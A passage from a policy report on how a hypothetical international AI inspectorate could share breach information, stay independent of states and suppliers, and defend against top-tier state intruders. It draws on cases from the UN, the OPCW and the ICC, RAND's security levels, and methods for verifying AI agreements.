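Flores Callejas and colleagues suggested information-sharing agreements with appropriate safeguards. These could limit who reads a report, forbid its use in sales or budget negotiations, and require recipients to delete it after a year. They could also settle whether anyone may pass the information to a government. About a third of the organizations reported some incidents to national authorities. Even with an agreement, each additional recipient gives intruders another place to steal the information from. Organizations would therefore do better to share traces of intrusions widely, but detailed accounts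 of their weaknesses with only a few people.

An AI inspectorate would also need to tell the companies it inspected about breaches, because its files would contain their secrets. A company would want to know quickly if an intruder had copied its information, and might refuse to cooperate if it expected to learn of a breach from a newspaper. But the warning could also show the company which of its files the inspectorate held. Governments could set out in the founding agreement how quickly the inspectorate must notify a company and how much it may reveal.

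### Whether practice has improved since 2021

The five breaches suggest that the public now hears about some of them sooner.

| Breach | When the organization knew | When the public knew | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | November 2016 | February 2019 | Press report on internal documents |
| UN in Geneva and Vienna | August 2019 | 29 January 2020 | Leaked internal report |
| UNDP | 27 March 2024 | 16 April 2024 | UNDP's own statement |
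| ICAO | Early January 2025 | 6 January 2025 | ICAO's own statement, after outside reports |
| WFP | May 2026, after the breach on the 14th | 31 May 2026 | WFP's message to aid recipients |

The public learned of the two breaches before 2021 from the press, five months or more later. In the three breaches since then, the organization involved made a statement within about three weeks. UNDP, ICAO and WFP also told, or began telling, the people affected.

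The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 2019 intrusion looked like espionage, and spies normally keep quiet about what they take. The UNDP case involved an extortionist, and ICAO was responding to reports that were already circulating. Neither organization could expect to keep its breach secret for long, so their statements are weak evidence that they would disclose a quiet intrusion by an intelligence service. The WFP breach is somewhat better evidence of a change, although a breach affecting 600,000 households would have been difficult to hide.

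There is even less evidence about the other two kinds of sharing. It is unclear whether more organizations now send traces to UNICC, or whether governing bodies hear about breaches sooner than in 2021. The JIU's formal recommendations set no deadline for reporting a breach to a governing body.

The EU's cybersecurity board published a count of significant incidents at EU bodies for 2025. UN organizations do not seem to publish a comparable total. UNICC could collect anonymous counts from them, using a common definition of a major incident, and publish only the yearly total. That total would miss undetected intrusions, but member states could compare it with the few breaches that reach the press.

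## Independence from member states, hosts and suppliers

ICAO and UNDP learned of their breaches from outsiders. International organizations depend on outsiders for much else, including money, software and policing around their buildings. A national ministry gets most of these from its own country, but an international organization may depend on a government it is investigating.

An organization is independent if no outsider can use its reliance on member states, hosts or suppliers to change its decisions or stop its work. There are four kinds of independence, and an organization can have some without the others.

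- **Legal independence** protects an organization from national courts and police. Its archives are inviolable, which means that no government may search or seize them, and its staff have immunity for their official work. A host state that sent police to copy an inspector's notes would violate it.
- **Financial independence** means that no payer can starve the organization. An agency that gets half its money from one government lacks it, even if that government has always paid on time.
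- **Technical independence** means that no supplier or host state can cut off the organization's systems or read its data. If only the organization has the key to its encrypted files, a cloud company cannot read them, but it can still close the account.
- **Informational independence** means that the organization can learn of an attack without relying on any single state. An agency that hears about intruders only from its host's intelligence service would probably never hear about an intrusion by that service.

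### What states owe an organization, and what it owes them

A 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are, and other organizations have similar protection under their own treaties and host agreements. Flores Callejas and colleagues treated it as settled that where such texts protect property and assets, they also protect digital assets and communications.

States have a legal duty to protect UN organizations. The organizations have to cooperate with national authorities only where this does not interfere with their independent work, so cooperation is in effect voluntary. They do not have to report a breach or hand over sensitive data. If intruders steal files from a UN agency in Geneva, for example, the agency can ask the Swiss police for help, but it can also refuse them access to its servers.

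Roughly one third of organizations reported incidents to national authorities, but few of these did so routinely, and most decided case by case. Many preferred to make contact informally, and only about a significant attack that might affect the host country or seriously damage the organization's reputation. Some officials admitted that they often neglected the option to report.

A UN organization has good reasons to hesitate before asking national authorities to investigate a cyberattack. Investigators who examine a server may see confidential files unrelated to the attack. Some countries have little expertise in such investigations, or treat offenders in ways the organization would not accept. If the suspect is a UN employee, the UN normally lifts the person's immunity and refers the case to their own country. Of the staff misconduct cases the UN referred to national authorities between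 2007, when it began publishing figures, and the time of the review, only one involved a breach of information security.

The inspectors approved of organizations that involved several officials in the decision. The department that lost the data weighs the effect on its work, lawyers advise on immunity, and security staff supply the evidence. The executive head then decides. This process is sensible but could take days during an attack, so organizations should settle these criteria in advance too.

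Legal independence mainly restrains governments that act openly. Immunity allows an organization to refuse a police search, but does little to stop an intelligence service from secretly copying the same files. A government that has not joined the treaty granting immunity may also not feel bound by it.

### Warnings that never arrived

Help also failed to reach organizations that would have accepted it. People told the inspectors that governments often had intelligence linking an attack to the UN system and were ready to share it, but did not know which organization to contact or how. As a result, organizations missed chances to stop intrusions.

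The usual diplomatic channels worked poorly for warning UN agencies about possible breaches. Suppose a government discovers that a server in its country is receiving files from a UN agency. If its foreign ministry sends a note to the agency's external relations office, the note may wait there for a week because nobody recognizes the string of numbers in it as a server address. A security analyst could search the agency's records for that address within an hour.

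Organizations also had difficulty knowing whom to contact in a government. A country's cyber response team may belong to its interior, defence or communications ministry, while an intelligence agency separately investigates politically motivated attacks. The inspectors suggested borrowing a practice from physical security, where senior UN officials ask the host government to name contacts with the authority to organize help in a crisis.

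UNICC was willing to pass information about incidents to governments on the organizations' behalf if the organizations formally gave it that role. It can see connections between attacks on different clients that no single client would notice. But some organizations might not want a shared supplier to tell a government about their breaches. Flores Callejas and colleagues left the question to the CEB's committee of senior managers and asked it to consider a common approach.

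An AI inspectorate could solve the simpler part of the problem cheaply by publishing one address for warnings and having a security analyst monitor it at all hours.

### The Russian team next to the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that its member states keep to the ban on chemical weapons. In April 2018 it was examining the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and preparing to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia, an OPCW member, had a strong interest in both cases.

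At a press conference that October, the Dutch defence ministry said four officers of Russia's military intelligence service had arrived on 10 April with diplomatic passports. It said they had parked a rented car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organization's Wi-Fi network. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped them on 13 April, and the Netherlands expelled them the same day. Russia said the men had been on a routine visit.

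The OPCW's legal protection did not deter the team, whose diplomatic passports shielded them from prosecution, but the Netherlands fulfilled its duty as host. The OPCW could have reduced the danger itself by keeping sensitive files off any wireless network, because a Wi-Fi signal can reach a car park, but it could not have searched a car on a hotel's land.

The OPCW depended for the warning on its host and on Britain, which had publicly blamed Russia for poisoning Skripal. It could therefore be seen as owing a favour to one side in a dispute it was examining. The OPCW's procedures offer some protection, because it based its finding about the Skripal poison on analyses by several designated laboratories, whose results would be hard to alter as a favour.

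One success also says little about how often such protection works, because the public rarely hears about teams that nobody catches.

### Two intrusions at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. It is not part of the UN system. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, Russia or Israel.

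The Court detected a serious intrusion in September 2023 and later called it "a targeted and sophisticated attack with the objective of espionage", as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Latest cyber-attack ‘contained’, says ICC* (2025). That description suggests a state was responsible but does not identify which one. Similar attempts had continued since, according to a summary of the Court's 2025 budget proposal from the ICC Assembly of States Parties, the body of member states that oversees the Court. The summary also mentioned seven arrest warrants against Court officials.

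A second intrusion followed in late June 2025. The ICC (2025) said on 30 June that its own alert and response mechanisms had swiftly discovered and contained it. This is a better result than ICAO's in 2016, when the warning came from outside. But the account is the Court's own, and the intruders may have been inside long before the first alert.

### How sanctions reached the Court's software

The United States openly put pressure on the International Criminal Court. It objects to the Court's claim of jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states, including Americans and Israelis. In February 2025 it sanctioned Karim Khan, the Court's chief prosecutor. It then sanctioned four judges in June, and two more judges and two other prosecutors in August, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

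Sanctions of this kind generally forbid Americans and American companies to do business with the person named. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* points out that the Court relied heavily on US technology companies for its daily work. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, and Khan moved to another provider.

It is still unclear who closed the account. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the Court. A Microsoft employee told the British Parliament that the Court itself had switched off the account, but the company later asked to correct that testimony. Dutch media reported that Microsoft said the sanctions required Khan to lose access. *Dari Kotak Surel Jaksa ICC ke Desktop NixOS* (2026), an Indonesian blog post by Bhyllabus l'énigme, summarizes the dispute, while heise online's *International Criminal Court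 Kicks Out Microsoft* simply states that Microsoft blocked the account.

Neither version is good for the Court. If Microsoft closed the account, a supplier was able to cut off a senior official because of a foreign government's order. If the Court closed it, perhaps to keep Microsoft's services for everyone else, the Court changed its conduct to satisfy that order.

By October 2025 the Court had decided to replace Microsoft's software on its 1,800 workstations with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, who heads the Court's administration, said the Court had to reduce its dependence even if this was "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term". The Court had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It had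 also found emergency solutions for banking and health insurance, and had paid staff months in advance.

Open-source software gives the Court more control, because the Court can keep running its copy even if the supplier leaves. But the Court may lose some of the protection that a very large supplier can offer. Suppose switching to it lowers the yearly chance of a cut-off from 5% to 1% but raises the chance of a serious intrusion from 5% to 7%. The switch is then worthwhile only if an intrusion would do less than twice as much harm as a cut-off.

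Choosing a European supplier does not remove the danger either. The Russian technology site CNews reports in *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up contracts with the Court, and it attributes such decisions to fear of US sanctions. The source is weak, but the fear would be rational. If a company earns $50,000 a year from the Court and $2 million from business that US sanctions could destroy, a 2.5% chance of being sanctioned cancels out the benefit.

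### Sanctions on the whole Court

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution. The measure blocks any assets the Court has under US jurisdiction and restricts its transactions with Americans. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), the US Treasury issued licences that exempt some activities, including IT services, the Court's pension plan and matters concerning its detainees. Another licence lets transactions necessary for the Court's operations continue for 180 days, until early April 2027.

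The exemption for IT services limits the harm, but the Treasury can withdraw it. The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give member states time to show progress on US concerns about the Court, so the licence also serves as a negotiating deadline.

The United States pays the Court no dues, so it had no contribution to withhold. Member states had paid about 94% of their 2026 dues by 30 April, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026). On that date the Court had €118.4 million in its general fund and €20.3 million in two reserve funds. But AFP's *Japan says to advance ICC funding after US sanctions* (2026) reported in November that officials worried about access to banks. The Court cannot pay salaries from its account if the bank refuses to transfer the money. Financial independence therefore requires protection from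 governments that can influence banks, even if they pay the organization nothing.

The Court's members mostly supported it. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said the Netherlands stood firmly behind the Court, although US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said he expected allies to join the action against it (both quoted in Lee (2026), *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). Japan, another US ally, promised to pay its yearly dues in advance. The leadership of the ICC's Assembly of States Parties called for the sanctions to be revoked immediately (*The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*). Three of the Court's judges were already suing the US government over the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

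The United States also had leverage as host of the UN. The ICC Assembly of States Parties had planned to meet at UN headquarters in New York in December 2026 but moved the session to The Hague. Its *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) cites US sanctions on Court officials and visa restrictions on some delegations and NGO representatives. *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that on 7 December the member states unanimously set terms for diplomatic contacts with the United States to soften or delay the sanctions. The sanctions were still in force.

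Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), suggested that the US administration may see the Court as a pilot for pressuring institutions. This is a guess about motives, but an AI inspectorate would have good reason to plan for similar pressure. It would investigate companies that powerful governments consider vital, and would probably buy chips and software from some of those companies.

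### Whether a body that needs states' intelligence can be independent of them

The OPCW case suggests an argument against the whole idea of an independent inspectorate:

1. The most capable intelligence services would try to break into the inspectorate.
2. The inspectorate could not detect all of these attempts itself.
3. It would therefore need warnings from other states' intelligence services.
4. A state that supplies warnings can withhold, delay or invent them.
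5. The inspectorate would try to keep such states satisfied, so it could not be independent of them.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is mostly right, although companies can also warn an organization, as Lockheed Martin's analyst did at ICAO. But companies are subject to their own governments too.

The argument is weaker if several states supply warnings, because no single state could then do much damage by staying silent. Suppose each state's service has a 50% chance of detecting and reporting an intrusion. If the inspectorate relies on one service, it loses its only source when that state takes offence. With three services that work independently, it has about an 88% chance of hearing from at least one, and still a 75% chance if one of them stops cooperating.

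However, the services would have to be independent of one another. Allies share intelligence, so three allied services might all miss the same intrusion or repeat the same mistake. They would also be unlikely to report one another's operations. An inspectorate would do better with sources in rival countries, because each would be eager to expose the other. Rivals might also invent accusations, so the inspectorate would need a way to check what they told it.

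Some warnings are easy to check against the inspectorate's own records, such as a government's claim that one of its servers contacts a certain address every night. A claim that a named inspector is a foreign agent is much harder to check, and a government might make it just to keep a capable inspector away from a site. The inspectorate could suspend people for no more than two days on an unsupported accusation. This would sometimes give a real spy more time, but it would also limit what a false accusation could achieve.

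UN organizations were badly placed to do such checks in 2021. Officials admitted that they could not reliably tell who was behind an attack, and many thought finding out was not worth the cost. This is reasonable for an agency that only wants to remove the intruder. An inspectorate would have more reason to identify the intruder, because it might be a government the inspectorate was about to inspect.

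The host state is the hardest part of the problem, because only its police can stop a car outside the building. Governments could choose a host that has no leading AI companies and so has less reason to spy on the inspectorate. But if that host is a small country, it may be easier to pressure and may have a weaker intelligence service. Even the Netherlands had help from Britain in 2018. Splitting the inspectorate between two countries would make it less dependent on either, but it would then have two buildings to guard.

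The last step of the argument also assumes that protection always brings influence. Police protect judges in many countries, and those judges still rule against the government, partly because the police do not set their salaries or decide how long they serve. An inspectorate could accept a warning from a state and still report that the state had broken the agreement, if the state could not retaliate by cutting its budget or removing its director. The argument shows that an inspectorate could not be independent of all states at once, but with several sources and secure funding it could be fairly independent of each state, except perhaps its host.

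### Which kind of funding protects independence

The table compares four ways to fund a hypothetical body that spends $100 million a year. The first two rows set the largest payer's share at 22%, the maximum for any member state in the UN's regular budget. The other percentages are assumptions.

| Source of money | Who could stop it | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessed dues | The largest payer | $22 million a year missing |
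| Dues for five years, paid at the start | The largest payer, at renewal | Nothing missing for five years, then $22 million a year |
| Endowment of $2.5 billion, with 4% withdrawn each year | A state where the money is invested | Up to $100 million a year missing |
| Levy on AI companies, 70% of it from one country | That country's government | $70 million a year missing |

Assessed dues spread the cost and give every member state a stake in the body, but states can pay late, as they do at the UN. A reserve would help the body cover the gap. With $50 million in reserve, it could cover an annual shortfall of $22 million for more than two years, but a shortfall of $70 million for less than nine months.

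Payment several years in advance lets the inspectorate publish an unwelcome finding without immediately losing money. But a government could wait until the renewal year to threaten its funding. A five-year budget may also be too small by its third year if AI companies build many more data centres than expected. The funding agreement could include automatic increases based on the number of sites to inspect.

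An endowment is the only one of the four that does not need regular new payments. But states that hesitate to pay $100 million a year are unlikely to provide $2.5 billion at once. A government could freeze the part invested in its country, as the US sanctions on the Court show, so the endowment's managers would have to spread the money across several countries. Member states would also lose a legitimate way to correct a wasteful or incompetent inspectorate, so they would need the power to remove its director for serious misconduct.

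Voluntary contributions usually give the least protection, because a donor can stop at any time or pay only for work it likes. They can also create technical dependence. By the end of 2025, states had pledged €40.27 million to a trust fund for the ICC prosecutor's office, with about €27 million (66%) for technological tools. The Court's budget committee thought the Court should assess how much it relies on particular suppliers and jurisdictions for the capabilities the fund pays for. This seems right, since a donated system can become a weakness if its supplier has to withdraw.

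### Lessons from paying for AI evaluations

A similar conflict arises when AI companies hire someone to check their systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines bodies that would assess whether AI systems meet set safety criteria. Frontier AI companies currently choose and pay most of their outside evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

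They compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors then relied on ratings that hid the real risk.

Their remedy is to separate payment from the choice of evaluator:

- The law would require companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund.
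- An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified.
- A separately governed administrator would assign evaluators to companies and pay them. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund.
- A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick one itself.
- Evaluators would get the same pay whether or not they found problems. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

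The closest existing model is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies. The law requires companies and brokers to fund it, and those that don't pay face legal action. Kalkar and colleagues contrast this with the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for that board's first six years, or about $22 million a year, but the board needs more money from Meta to continue. A permanent endowment paying the same amount each year would have needed about $540 million at a 4% withdrawal rate.

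Much of this would work for states. An inspectorate's founding agreement could fix each state's share by formula, require payment in advance and forbid payments for particular inspections. If a government offered $5 million for an inspection of a rival's data centre, the money would go into the general fund, and the inspectorate would still choose its sites by its own criteria. Inspectors' pay would not depend on how many violations they found.

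The comparison with rating agencies fits less well because there would be only one inspectorate, so states could not shop around for a lenient one. They could still threaten to leave the agreement, and that might be a stronger threat because the departure of a leading AI power could make inspections elsewhere seem pointless.

The larger difference is that a legislature can compel a company to pay, but no legislature has authority over states. The UN Charter's main penalty for not paying is that a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' dues, which may not worry a powerful country much. States would also write the inspectorate's rules, fund it, sit on its governing body and be inspected by it. Kalkar and colleagues want to divide such roles among separate bodies. An international agreement can do so only in part, for example by letting a board of experts with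 fixed terms approve spending within a total that states set.

A levy on AI companies would still depend on their governments, even though the companies would pay, because national laws would have to impose it. Congress could repeal the US levy, and sanctions like those on the ICC could stop American companies from paying even if the law remained. Companies might also gain influence when governments review the fee. Kalkar and colleagues cite as a model the fees that drug companies pay towards the US government's review of new medicines. But Congress has to renew those fees every five years, after the regulator negotiates with the industry.

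A levy would be safer as a supplement to dues than as the main source of money. If it supplied 20% of the $100 million budget and one country's companies paid 70% of it, that country could block $14 million a year. If the same country also paid 22% of the remaining $80 million in dues, it could withhold another $17.6 million. Together that is almost a third of the budget, although neither share looks dangerous by itself, so the founding agreement would have to cap each country's combined share of dues and levies.

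## What it means to withstand a top-tier state intruder

Even reliable funding would not help an AI inspectorate much if a government could read its plans or change its records. Its most dangerous opponent would be a top-tier state intruder, meaning one of the best-resourced intelligence services. Such a service can combine hacking, recruited insiders, physical access and tampered equipment. Withstanding it can mean keeping it out, detecting it in time, or limiting the damage when it gets in. An inspectorate would need some of each, and the right mix depends on the information it holds.

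### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The US research organization RAND (2024) set out the usual vocabulary for describing attackers and defenses in a report on protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. It sorted attackers' operations into five numbered classes by their resources and defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

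| Class and level | Rough limit on resources for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Criminal groups, and insiders using their own access |
| 4 | 100 specialists from several fields, a year, $10 million, state support | Many intelligence agencies |
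| 5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, state access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in several rows. The earlier example of 20 specialists with $5 million a year would be class 4. The leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a few class 5 operations. A state hiding a forbidden AI project might well use one of those few against the inspectorate.

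RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5, the top of its scale, than for level 4. It says a level 4 system can "likely" stop most class 4 operations, but describes a level 5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most class 5 operations.

At level 5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and even people with approved access cannot carry large amounts of data out. Software and hardware come from inside the organization or from extremely reliable suppliers. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

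Level 5 also includes eight independent layers of security, compared with four at level 4. If each layer stopped only half of all attempts, eight would let through one attempt in 256. That figure holds only if the layers are independent, and an administrator with access to several of them could defeat all of those at once.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. The upper part of the scale is therefore informed opinion, partly because the public never hears about most attacks of this kind, as national security experts told RAND.

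### Whether anyone can reach level 5

RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Researchers have since been more optimistic, mainly about small and simple systems.

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale level 5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He found that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states, and he proposed starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Most of the cost comes from the size of the data centres, so the estimate is a poor guide to what an inspectorate would pay to protect a few rooms of files.

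*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make level 5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. The draft comes from a task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. It focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips, so that a company could later switch to level 5 within six months. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* supports starting early, because security features are cheaper to build in from the start and sometimes impossible to add later.

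Thiergart and colleagues left several questions open, including whether private employers could vet staff well enough without government help and whether even multiple layers of encryption could protect a long-distance link between two sites from a top-tier state. An inspectorate would face both problems, and vetting would be harder for it because its staff would come from rival countries and no single government could vet them all.

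RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the most hopeful of these works. It describes level 5 facilities for running finished models and concludes that builders could start now with proven technology. The designs use data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. For this level of security, operators have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter.

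These are still plans. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, and the task force calls its draft version 0.1. The plans make it plausible that a small, isolated system could reach level 5 by the end of the decade. Stronger evidence would come from the kind of exercise Nevo proposes, in which government teams attack such a facility with everything a hostile state might use.

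### What carries over to an inspectorate

RAND's classes of attacker apply to an inspectorate without much change, but some of the defences do not.

Model weights are easier to guard because they are very large. Suppose an isolated network can send out at most 100 kilobytes per second. A thief would need almost four months to copy a one-terabyte model and would probably be caught first, but could copy a 50-kilobyte inspection schedule in half a second.

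A closer comparison is with the techniques and know-how that AI companies use to build their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to this knowledge, which exists in documents, messages and people's heads. A spy can get it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about human sources, including employees who give something away by accident.

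The main remedy was to divide knowledge so that few people or computers held all of it. In an inspectorate, the team visiting one data centre would not need to know when another team was visiting the next. But colleagues who cannot compare notes may miss a pattern across sites.

Inspectors would also often stay in hotels in the country they were inspecting. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign intelligence service working in secret, and warns that organizations have a much harder time where the local service is willing to use state power against them.

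RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, while the 2026 draft standard also covers tampering and loss of service. An inspectorate would need the broader coverage, because a violator could benefit as much from falsifying its records as from stealing them.

### What an inspectorate would hold

An AI inspectorate would probably hold six kinds of sensitive material.

| Material | Most harmful event | Reason |
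|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing sites | Tampering | A changed entry can make an undeclared site look declared |
| Inspection schedules | Theft | A violator can remove evidence before the visit |
| Monitoring data | Tampering | A false record can hide a violation or invent one |
| Signing keys | Theft | The thief can forge messages that look genuine |
| Companies' secrets | Theft | Nobody can take back a copied secret |
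| Reports from insiders | Theft | The author may face prison or worse |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish declarations of who owns AI chips from declarations of what the chips do. They consider ownership less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of use would be more sensitive because they would include models, data and code. If an inspectorate held these in readable form, they would fall into the same category as the companies' secrets.

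A stolen inspection schedule is dangerous only until the inspection takes place. If the inspectorate discovers the theft a day before, it can change the date. Tampering with the schedule would do less harm than stealing it, since inspectors sent to the wrong building would soon notice.

**Monitoring data** could include camera footage, power readings and records of traffic between chips. An outage is less serious than a convincing forgery because everyone can see that data are missing. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as thousands of chips running for several months. If a forbidden project needs 5,000 chips for 90 days, a two-week outage could hide at most about 16% of it. Repeated outages would be more serious, and the inspectorate should treat them as suspicious.

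**Signing keys.** A signing key is a secret number used to mark a message so that others can check who sent it. Inspectors could sign their reports this way, and chips could sign their messages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that use signatures to prove their location. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A stolen key therefore lets the thief tamper with other records. Losing access to a key can also stop work, but the inspectorate could issue a new one.

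Theft of a company's secrets from the inspectorate could give a rival years of research at once. It would also discourage other companies from cooperating, including those whose secrets were safe.

Removing an insider's name from a report may not be enough to hide their identity. If only three people knew about a hidden training run, a report that describes it narrows the search to those three.

Theft is the worst event in four of the six rows. But tampering affects the inspectorate's main product, findings that other states believe. A government accused of a violation would have an easy defence if it could show that intruders had accessed the inspectorate's records.

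### Keeping out, noticing and losing little

RAND's levels mostly measure **keeping the intruder out**. This is the most natural meaning of "withstand", but it is a hard standard to meet for long. Suppose a defence stops 90% of class 5 operations, and rival states attempt 15 of them over ten years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 15 fail is about 21%, so even a defence this good would probably be breached at least once in the decade.

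**Noticing in time** means detecting the intrusion while a response can still help. The inspectorate can move an inspection or replace a key, but it cannot undo the theft of a company's secret by a rival. A warning helps an insider only if they still have time to reach safety. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

Detecting changes to a record is easier than detecting that someone has read it. A computer can turn any file into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. If five rival governments each keep the fingerprints of the inspectorate's records, an intruder who alters a record would also have to alter all five copies of its fingerprint to avoid detection. The governments would not need to see the records. Checking fingerprints would not reveal a record that was false from the start, for example because someone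 had tampered with the power meter.

**Losing little when breached** means designing systems so that a successful intruder finds little of value. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies a similar approach to AI data centres, starting with the losses an operator must avoid and then considering particular threats. An inspectorate taking this approach would have to decide how much information it needs to hold at all.

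### How to check data without taking them away

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements tries to confirm that a company follows the rules without giving inspectors its secrets. Baker and colleagues describe one method called Confidential Computing, which relies on security features inside chips. It works roughly like this:

1. The company encrypts its model and data, and the inspectorate encrypts its test.
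2. Both sides examine the program that will run the test and agree to it.
3. The chip lets only that program read the encrypted material.
4. The program gives a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail", with a signature that shows where it came from.

The inspectors never see the model, and the company never sees the test, so it can't train the model just to pass. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 125 bytes of information, far too little to smuggle out a model.

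Today's chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a top-tier state intruder. Baker and colleagues expect attackers can break current versions, and say a state could get around the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress. As an alternative, they suggest small computing clusters that both sides can guard and inspect. Such a cluster could take in large amounts of data but release only a short result.

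MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines isolated machines with spot checks. A data centre's operator commits to its records in advance, for example by handing over digital fingerprints of them, and inspectors then choose some records at random to examine more closely. Several different computers repeat the calculations, and the system wipes their memory afterwards.

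A small spot check can catch false records if there are enough of them. Suppose an operator commits to a million records and inspectors check 1,000. If 0.5% of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. If only 100 of the million are false, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling therefore suits rules about large projects, and Baker and colleagues also concentrate on such rules.

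Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order can change the result. Suppose a chip stores any number above 127 as 127. If it adds 50 to 127 and then subtracts 50, it gets 77. If it first adds 50 and −50, and then adds 127, it gets 127. Inspectors would need to tell these harmless differences from false records.

Inspectors could also learn a lot from the traffic between machines. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, an automated checker could use this traffic to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models and is not doing unreported training. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that such methods would let governments curb misuse without invading users' privacy.

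Rival states would still have to trust the checking device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' results differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one device in a thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

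Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. But cameras inside a data centre produce the kind of sensitive record that the newer methods are meant to avoid, so an inspectorate that started soon would have more sensitive data to protect.

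### One archive or sealed data on site

An inspectorate could copy everything it might need into one central archive, or it could leave the data encrypted at each site and keep only declarations, verdicts and fingerprints.

Suppose 40 companies are under inspection, and each has a 10% chance per year that a state will steal secrets from that company's systems. On average, four companies would lose their secrets each year. If the inspectorate also keeps a copy of everything in an archive with the same 10% chance of a breach, the average rises to 7.6, and about once every ten years all 40 companies would lose their secrets together.

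The real difference is probably larger, because holding less could make the inspectorate a less valuable target. An archive with the secrets of every leading AI company would justify a class 5 operation, while a collection of site addresses and verdicts might attract only class 4 operations.

Sealed data are vulnerable because they stay with the company under inspection, which could destroy them and blame a fire. Fingerprints would show that the company had changed or replaced a file, but could not restore the original. The agreement could treat unexplained losses as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors can assume the worst when a state refuses to cooperate. The encryption could require a key from each side, so that neither the company nor the inspectorate could open the files alone.

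Some material can't stay on site. An insider's report, for example, can't stay with the employer it accuses. Aarne and Petrie also expect an international body to need a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. Verdicts can't be trusted if someone steals the keys that sign them, so holding less data makes the signing keys more important. These items could go into a small level 5 system, which would be easier to defend than a large archive.

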